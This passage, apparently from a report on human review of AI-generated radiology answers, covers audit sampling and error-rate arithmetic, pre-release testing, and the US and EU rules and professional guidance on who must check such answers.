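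None of these signals would be likely to flag the advice about the transplant patient's lung nodule. The doctor's question didn't mention her transplant, so a model would probably quote the Fleischner rule in all 15 replies, and other models would agree with it. When an answer is wrong because the question left out a fact about the patient, it looks the same as a correct answer about a patient for whom that fact isn't true.

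In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a related failure. They gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and calculated eight uncertainty measures. They then replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty hardly changed, so a rule that sends answers for review when uncertainty is high would have missed the drop. The measures also worked worst on the kinds of image where the models were least accurate.

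Uncertainty on the original question helped to predict which answers would fail after the change. Although uncertainty is a poor warning sign in daily use, a developer could use it before release to find fragile answers and write harder variants of their questions.

### Auditing a sample

An audit can find errors that a signal misses if it includes answers the signal passed. In Hall's interview, Nina Kottler, a radiologist at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes a suitable method, though for AI that reads scans. A language model compares each radiologist's report with the AI's finding and sorts the cases by whether the two agree. A radiologist then reads some cases from both groups and extrapolates to the rest.

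With text answers, a second model's answer could take the place of the radiologist's report. Suppose the invented department collects 4,000 answers in a month, and the two models disagree on 400 of them. A radiologist reads 100 answers from each group and finds 30 errors where the models disagreed and two where they agreed. The estimated total is

0.30 × 400 + 0.02 × 3,600 = 120 + 72 = 192 errors,

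or 4.8% of the answers. If the radiologist had read only the disagreements, the estimate would have left out 72 errors, more than a third of the total. The 72 is very uncertain, though, because it comes from just two errors, so the larger group deserves most of the reading time.

Auditors should first read an answer without knowing how the software scored it. In the study by Shin and colleagues, an LLM judge scored all 12,000 answers, and three radiologists independently rated a random 10% without seeing its scores. Where their ratings differed from the judge's, they met with a senior colleague and read the judge's reasons before settling on a final rating. The judge matched these final ratings 90.5% of the time. That figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because its reasons had influenced the final ratings. A hospital can avoid this problem by also recording how often the judge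 matched the radiologists' initial, blinded ratings.

A small audit can detect only large changes in the error rate. A department that reviews ten answers a day checks about 200 a month. If 5% of them are wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about three percentage points either way, so the department would probably notice if the error rate doubled but not if it rose to 7%. Rare, dangerous answers are even harder to find. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one.

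### Testing before release

Before doctors use the system, the hospital should test it with questions that its own doctors ask. Published test sets consist mostly of diagnostic puzzles, while local questions depend on the hospital's scanners, protocols and habits, including which facts referring doctors tend to leave out. Pairs of questions that differ in one fact are especially useful. For example, one question might describe a patient on metformin with a stable eGFR of 38, and the other might describe the same patient with acute kidney injury. The advice should differ, so if the system gives the same advice for both, it has not taken the kidney injury into account.

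Some test questions should have no answer in the corpus. A tester can ask about a protocol the hospital doesn't use, or remove a chapter and ask a question that only that chapter answers. Testers must mark a response as correct if it says that the documents don't cover the question. Instructions can affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which tests models on medical multiple-choice questions, adding an explicit option not to answer had the largest effect. The paper also uses a method that gives each question a set of plausible answers, which is larger when the model is less sure. Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more refusals, so set size is another possible signal for review.

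A system that tests well may do worse after a change of model. In the study by Farajiamiri and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 154 of the 169 questions right and MiniMax-M2.5 got 135, although both had the same evidence reports. A hospital that switched from Gemini to MiniMax to save money would get 19 more of these questions wrong, even with the same corpus and search software. In oral surgery, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that retrieval from a German guideline mainly helped the weaker models. The gain was somewhat larger with a second guideline, which was tested with only 20 questions. A change to either the model or the documents therefore calls for a new test.

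Testers can save time on a retest by running the old questions again and reading only the answers whose meaning has changed. Software can identify these answers, but someone should check a sample of those it marks as unchanged, because it might overlook a missing "not". Some questions should be kept secret from the developers, because once they have corrected the system's mistakes on a question, a right answer to it is no longer much evidence that the system will answer new questions correctly.

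Busch and colleagues recommend updating the documents in small steps at quiet times, with version control, human validation and a quick way to return to the previous version. Small steps also make errors easier to trace. If a hospital replaces the model and three guidelines on the same night and the answers get worse, it won't know which change to reverse.

### The rule of three

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance is 5%:

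(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be about 3% after 100 answers without an error, such as the hallucination-free set in the study by Wada and colleagues. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

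The required number rises quickly once errors appear.

| Errors found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

A hospital should plan to review more than 300 answers even if it expects the system to pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing 300 answers without an error. The hospital also has to decide in advance how many errors still count as a pass. Otherwise testers may be tempted to keep adding questions until the result looks good.

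The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 answers shows only that the rate of noticeable errors is below 1%, and the true rate could be 2%. They would need 600 answers to show that the true rate is below 1%. The answers must also be independent, so asking one question 300 times isn't enough. Each risky type of question needs its own test, because 300 questions about fasting show nothing about contrast doses. Checking 300 answers at eight minutes each takes 40 hours.

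A system that gets 10% of its answers wrong would fail a 1% target for all errors almost immediately, so setting that target is pointless. The arithmetic is more useful for specific dangerous errors, such as recommending an overdose of contrast medium or advising that a patient continue a drug they must stop.

### A chatbot before the doctor's consultation

A hospital can sometimes avoid choosing between regimes by using the system just before a conversation that a doctor would have anyway. Busch and colleagues tested this in Munich with 86 patients who were about to have a CT scan. Half of them first used a chatbot on a tablet. The chatbot retrieved paragraphs from the hospital's information material about the scan's purpose, procedure, alternatives, precautions and possible side effects, and GPT-4o used these to answer the patients' questions. Every patient then saw a doctor, because by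 law a doctor had to obtain their written consent.

The median consultation lasted 120 seconds when patients had used the chatbot first and 195 seconds when they had not (*P* = 0.04). Saving 75 seconds on each of 30 patients a day would free up about 38 minutes. Patients rated the clarity of the information almost equally, at 8.6 out of 10 for the chatbot and 8.9 for the doctor. Doctors were better at relieving worries. On a scale where higher scores meant fewer remaining concerns about the scan, patients who had seen a doctor averaged 8.3, and those who had used the chatbot but not yet seen a doctor averaged 6.5. When the 43 chatbot users were later asked which they preferred, 30 had no preference, eight chose the doctor and five chose the chatbot.

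The doctor's conversation with the patient is a different safeguard from reviewing each answer. Patients read the chatbot's answers before any doctor had checked them, and the study doesn't describe the doctors reading the chats before the consultation. A doctor could correct a misunderstanding only if it came up. But nobody acted on an answer until the patient and doctor had spoken, and the patient could supply facts missing from the record. Showing the doctor the patient's questions, especially any about allergies, medicines or pregnancy, would strengthen this safeguard with little extra work.

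Two radiologists also rated all 43 chats. Both strongly agreed that every chat was scientifically sound and considered every chat up to date. By the rule of three, even finding no errors in 43 chats would be compatible with errors in up to 7% of chats. The study also took place in one hospital on four days, and shorter consultations aren't necessarily better. A trial could test patients' knowledge afterwards and count how many relevant facts, such as an earlier contrast reaction, came up in each group.

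### Questions that always need review

Uncertainty signals depend on what is in the text, so a hospital needs a separate rule for questions where the main danger lies outside the text. A practical rule can be based on the type of question. Predicting the severity of each possible error is impractical because radiologists barely agreed on severity when they tried to judge it. Accuracy also varies by question type. In Shin and colleagues' study, the models explained terminology correctly 98.1% of the time, but only 82.3% of their answers were fully accurate when patients asked how certain a diagnosis was.

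The following list is a proposal and would need local testing.

| Type of question | Why a person should always check the answer |
|---|---|
| Contrast or drug advice for a particular patient | The question may omit kidney function, an allergy or another medicine, and harm can follow within hours |
| Children, pregnancy, transplants, cancer | General rules often exclude these patients, and the search may miss the exclusion |
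| Whether a patient can go without a scan or follow-up | If the answer is wrongly reassuring, nobody may look again until the disease has progressed |
| Diagnosis or cancer stage | Several answers can sound plausible, and the choice of treatment may depend on the right one |
| Topics on which authorities disagree | The sources can support opposite answers, so the hospital has to choose which to follow |

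The signal could instead screen answers to general questions, such as what a term means or which sequences a standard protocol includes, with an audit of the answers that pass. A doctor who misreads a definition will often find out soon, and these answers depend less on who the patient is. But a question that sounds general can be about a particular patient, as the one about the 5 mm nodule was. Software that guesses this from the wording would have let the nodule question through, so the form should ask the doctor whether the answer is for a specific patient and send it to a reviewer if so.

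In the invented department, suppose 80 of the 200 daily questions are of types that always need review. The signal marks a quarter of the other 120, and an auditor reads ten of the remaining 90. Reviewers then read 110 answers before use and ten afterwards, which takes eight hours a day instead of the 13.3 needed to review all 200. If most questions concerned specific patients, this time saving would largely disappear. The hospital could take a type off the list after a large enough test, but should put it back whenever the model or the relevant guideline changes, until the new version has passed the same test.

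## What law and professional guidance ask of the reviewer

The law limits a hospital's freedom to decide which AI answers a person checks. Several American and European rules depend on whether a qualified person reviews, or at least could review, an AI system's output. The duty may fall on the software's maker, the clinic that sends a message or the doctor who keeps the record.

### When the software is a medical device in the United States

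The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. The agency's current interpretation of that exclusion is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is non-binding, but the statute behind it is binding. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

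1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

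A text-only radiology system can meet the first criterion because the FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information. Software that analyzes the scan itself remains a device. Whether a text-only system meets the second criterion depends partly on the sources it searches. A collection of clinical guidelines should qualify, but an open web search might not, because the FDA expects developers to use sources that are verifiably well understood and accepted.

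The third criterion is harder to meet for a system that gives a single answer. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but treats a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction as going beyond a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the 2022 version of the guidance drew criticism. Under the more lenient 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples closely resembles the systems in the radiology studies. The software uses a radiologist's findings and clinical guidelines to draft a summary with a specific diagnosis, and a professional then reviews, revises and finalises the draft.

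On the metformin question, the American College of Radiology and the FDA's own drug advice disagree about whether a patient with a stable eGFR of 38 should stop the drug. If both options are clinically appropriate, a system that answers only "continue" may not qualify for the exception. An answer that presents both rules would fit the third criterion better.

### Answers with and without citations

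For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the developer built and tested it. Users should have access to the sources, including the date or version of any guideline. The output should also include relevant patient information and identify anything missing. Developers may use another approach if it still enables independent review.

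The answer about the woman on metformin cited a chapter of the contrast manual, so a doctor could find the rule. But a citation alone doesn't meet these recommendations. The software should also show how her details match the rule's conditions and flag that the question left out whether she had acute kidney injury.

An answer without a source, such as RadioRAG's one-sentence diagnosis of the boy's liver tumour, is much less likely to qualify unless the software displays the retrieved articles beside it. FDA official Aneesh Deoras explained at the agency's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

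The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and doesn't require a doctor to open the source. The guidance discusses automation bias, including following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and suggests that some developers may need to test usability. But when someone asked what evidence such a test should produce, Deoras replied that the agency had no specific recommendations. A developer could therefore satisfy the guidance without measuring how many wrong answers reviewers catch.

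### Urgent questions

Good citations don't help if the doctor has no time to read them. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its output independently.

Two of its examples start from a radiologist's written findings. In one, software uses the head CT report of a patient with a suspected stroke to advise whether to start a particular drug. In the other, it uses reported imaging findings to decide whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre. Neither program analyses an image, yet the FDA classes both as devices. Both also fail the third criterion because they give a specific instruction.

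The agency has not set a limit in hours for what counts as time-critical. According to Deoras, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but software that warns of harm within 24 hours does not always fail it. Use in acute care does not automatically make software a device. A question about contrast would probably count as time-critical if the patient is already on the scanner table, but probably not if the scan is next week.

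The exclusion is also limited to software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if a doctor speaks to them later. In the United States, a chatbot like the one in Munich would not qualify for the exclusion if it gave patients any recommendation about their care.

### Review under California and Texas law

State laws regulate clinics and doctors more directly. California's AB 3030 covers AI-generated messages to patients, and Texas's SB 1188 covers doctors who use AI for diagnosis.

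| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 1 January 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Applies to | AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information | AI used for diagnostic purposes, including advice on treatment based on a patient's record |
| Who has the duty | Health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices | The individual health care practitioner |
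| Main duty | Add a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human | Review all records created with AI and disclose the use of AI to patients |
| What review changes | The clinic no longer has to add either | The practitioner meets one condition for using AI but must still disclose it |

California requires a clinic to tell a patient when AI generated a message and how to reach a person, unless the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2024). The state does not require this review. For example, if a clinic's system writes to a patient about whether to stop metformin before a scan, the clinic can leave out both pieces of information if a licensed nurse has read and reviewed the message.

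The exemption does not require the reviewer to be a radiologist, spend a minimum amount of time or compare the message with its source. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) interprets it as covering messages that a provider has reviewed before the clinic sends them, so a later audit would not count. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensed facilities face separate enforcement under the health code. The law does not cover an answer that only a doctor sees, because it is not a message to a patient.

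Texas law is stricter and places the duty more directly on the individual practitioner. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids that use, and they review all records created with AI. Checking only a sample would therefore not be enough. The review must also be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

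It is less clear which answers become records. If a radiologist copies the system's advice into a report, the report is plausibly a record created with AI. If a doctor only reads an answer on the screen, this provision may not require a review, although the doctor may still have to tell the patient about using AI.

An earlier version of the bill required practitioners to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. A House amendment replaced this requirement with the reference to the Medical Board's standards for records. The final text therefore does not separately require practitioners to establish that the data is accurate, and what counts as an adequate review depends on the board's standards.

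The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation of the Texas law, $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one, and $250,000 if someone knowingly uses protected health information for financial gain. After three or more violations, a licensing agency can also suspend or revoke a licence.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

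Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is closer to what a radiologist needs than an instruction to review everything. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires a check of every medical answer. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, which is unrelated to radiology.

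Whether these duties apply to a radiology answering system depends mainly on whether it is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, that depends on the maker's intended purpose. A search tool that only finds passages in a textbook is usually not a device, while software intended to help diagnose or treat individual patients usually is. If the software's output informs diagnostic or treatment decisions, it generally falls in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. An AI system that is a medical device and needs this assessment is high-risk under the AI Act.

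The date on which the high-risk rules start to apply depends on the route by which a system became high-risk. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed these rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as employment and law enforcement
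- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that medical devices belong to the second group. An answering system that is high-risk because it is a medical device therefore has until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year later than the original deadline. The December 2027 date could matter for a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists emergency triage separately.

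Two other changes in the Omnibus could affect reviewers. The European Commission can limit overlapping requirements of the AI Act if medical device law already gives equivalent protection, so some high-risk duties may become narrower for devices before 2028. The Omnibus also weakens the rule on staff training, which now requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

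The new definition of a "safety component" excludes functions that only assist users or improve efficiency. This exclusion is of limited help to developers of answering systems, because a system that is itself a medical device can be high-risk even if it is not a safety component.

Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market before the deadline for the high-risk rules generally don't have to comply unless their makers significantly modify them. Those intended for public authorities have a later deadline. The exception for modified systems matters for retrieval-augmented systems because hospitals and suppliers often change the documents and models. Loading a new edition of a guideline seems unlikely to count as a significant modification, but replacing the answering model might.

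Developers also lack detailed technical standards. According to European Parliament Research, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. A developer who follows such a standard is presumed to comply. Until one covers human oversight, developers have to work out for themselves what "effective" oversight means for a text answer. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of the delay.

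### Guidance from radiology societies

The 2024 statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* advises departments to evaluate a tool before they rely on it and to keep monitoring it for a decline in performance. The American College of Radiology, the RSNA and the European Society of Radiology issued the statement with their Canadian and Australasian counterparts.

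The statement's advice is useful for choosing and auditing a system. But it is mainly about tools that analyse images, and it does not give a procedure for verifying a written answer claim by claim.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

A reviewer who rejects an AI answer may also worry about being sued if the answer turns out to be right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist being sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan, then decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient in four of the five versions.

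| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when AI had found what the radiologist missed. When AI had missed it too, they were not clearly more lenient than when the radiologist had not used AI. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms largely removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the drop in blame was small enough to be due to chance.

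An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), used treatment advice, which is closer to a text answer, though the doctor was not a radiologist. It varied whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor followed the advice. Doctors were less likely to be judged liable when they accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly lower their risk.

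Both experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to agree with AI when its advice is conventional. This could strengthen automation bias, especially for answers that quote a well-known guideline but overlook an exclusion. However, participants read short written cases alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and follow a judge's instructions, which could change the result. In every version of the radiology experiment, the radiologist had missed an abnormality, so the experiment did not test how jurors would treat one who approved a wrong AI answer.

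The false-alarm result gives hospitals a practical reason to keep audit figures. If a radiologist rejects an answer that later proves correct, figures showing that the system often gets similar questions wrong may help explain the decision. A written reason for the rejection, citing the source the radiologist relied on, would probably help more, but these experiments did not test that.

### The dispute over mandatory sign-off

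Supporters of mandatory sign-off want a named professional to take responsibility for each answer before anyone acts on it. The patient then knows whom to ask, and a licensing board knows whom to investigate. Without a signature, the hospital, the software company, the supplier of the language model and the publisher of the guideline may share responsibility, and each can blame the others. A reviewer who has to sign also has a reason to refuse a doubtful answer.

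Critics object that requiring a signature can put blame on the reviewer without making the answer safer. Suppose the invented radiology department has to sign off all 200 daily answers but gives its reviewers only two hours, or 36 seconds per answer instead of four minutes. If a reviewer then misses the woman's acute kidney injury, the record will show that a qualified person approved the advice, but not that the hospital gave them too little time to check it properly. Even reviewers with enough time miss many errors, so a signature is weak evidence that an answer is right.

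Supporters can reply that this is an argument for better working conditions, since a hospital can hire more reviewers or send them fewer answers. That reply is persuasive only if the hospital has a duty to do so. Article 26 of the AI Act comes close to such a duty by requiring support for the people who oversee a high-risk system. The Texas law requires the practitioner to review but does not require the employer to provide time for it.

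A hospital could reduce the problem by making the signature more specific. The reviewer might confirm that they compared each claim with its source, checked the patient's record, or did both. The software could record how long the answer was open and which sources the reviewer opened, and the hospital could let reviewers return an answer unsigned if they lacked time. Such records would make it easier to tell whether a reviewer was careless or had an impossible workload, but the hospital could also use them to monitor staff.

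Some hospital managers would like to remove the requirement for a radiologist in some cases. In April 2026, the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulations allowed it, and that doing so would bring major savings. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), he also claimed that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers.

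His proposal concerns reading images, so it does not directly support releasing text answers unchecked. A program that finds cancers on mammograms may still be unable to determine whether a patient with failing kidneys can continue metformin. For image reading too, the hospital and the software company would need to agree in advance which of them would be responsible for a missed cancer once the radiologist was no longer involved.
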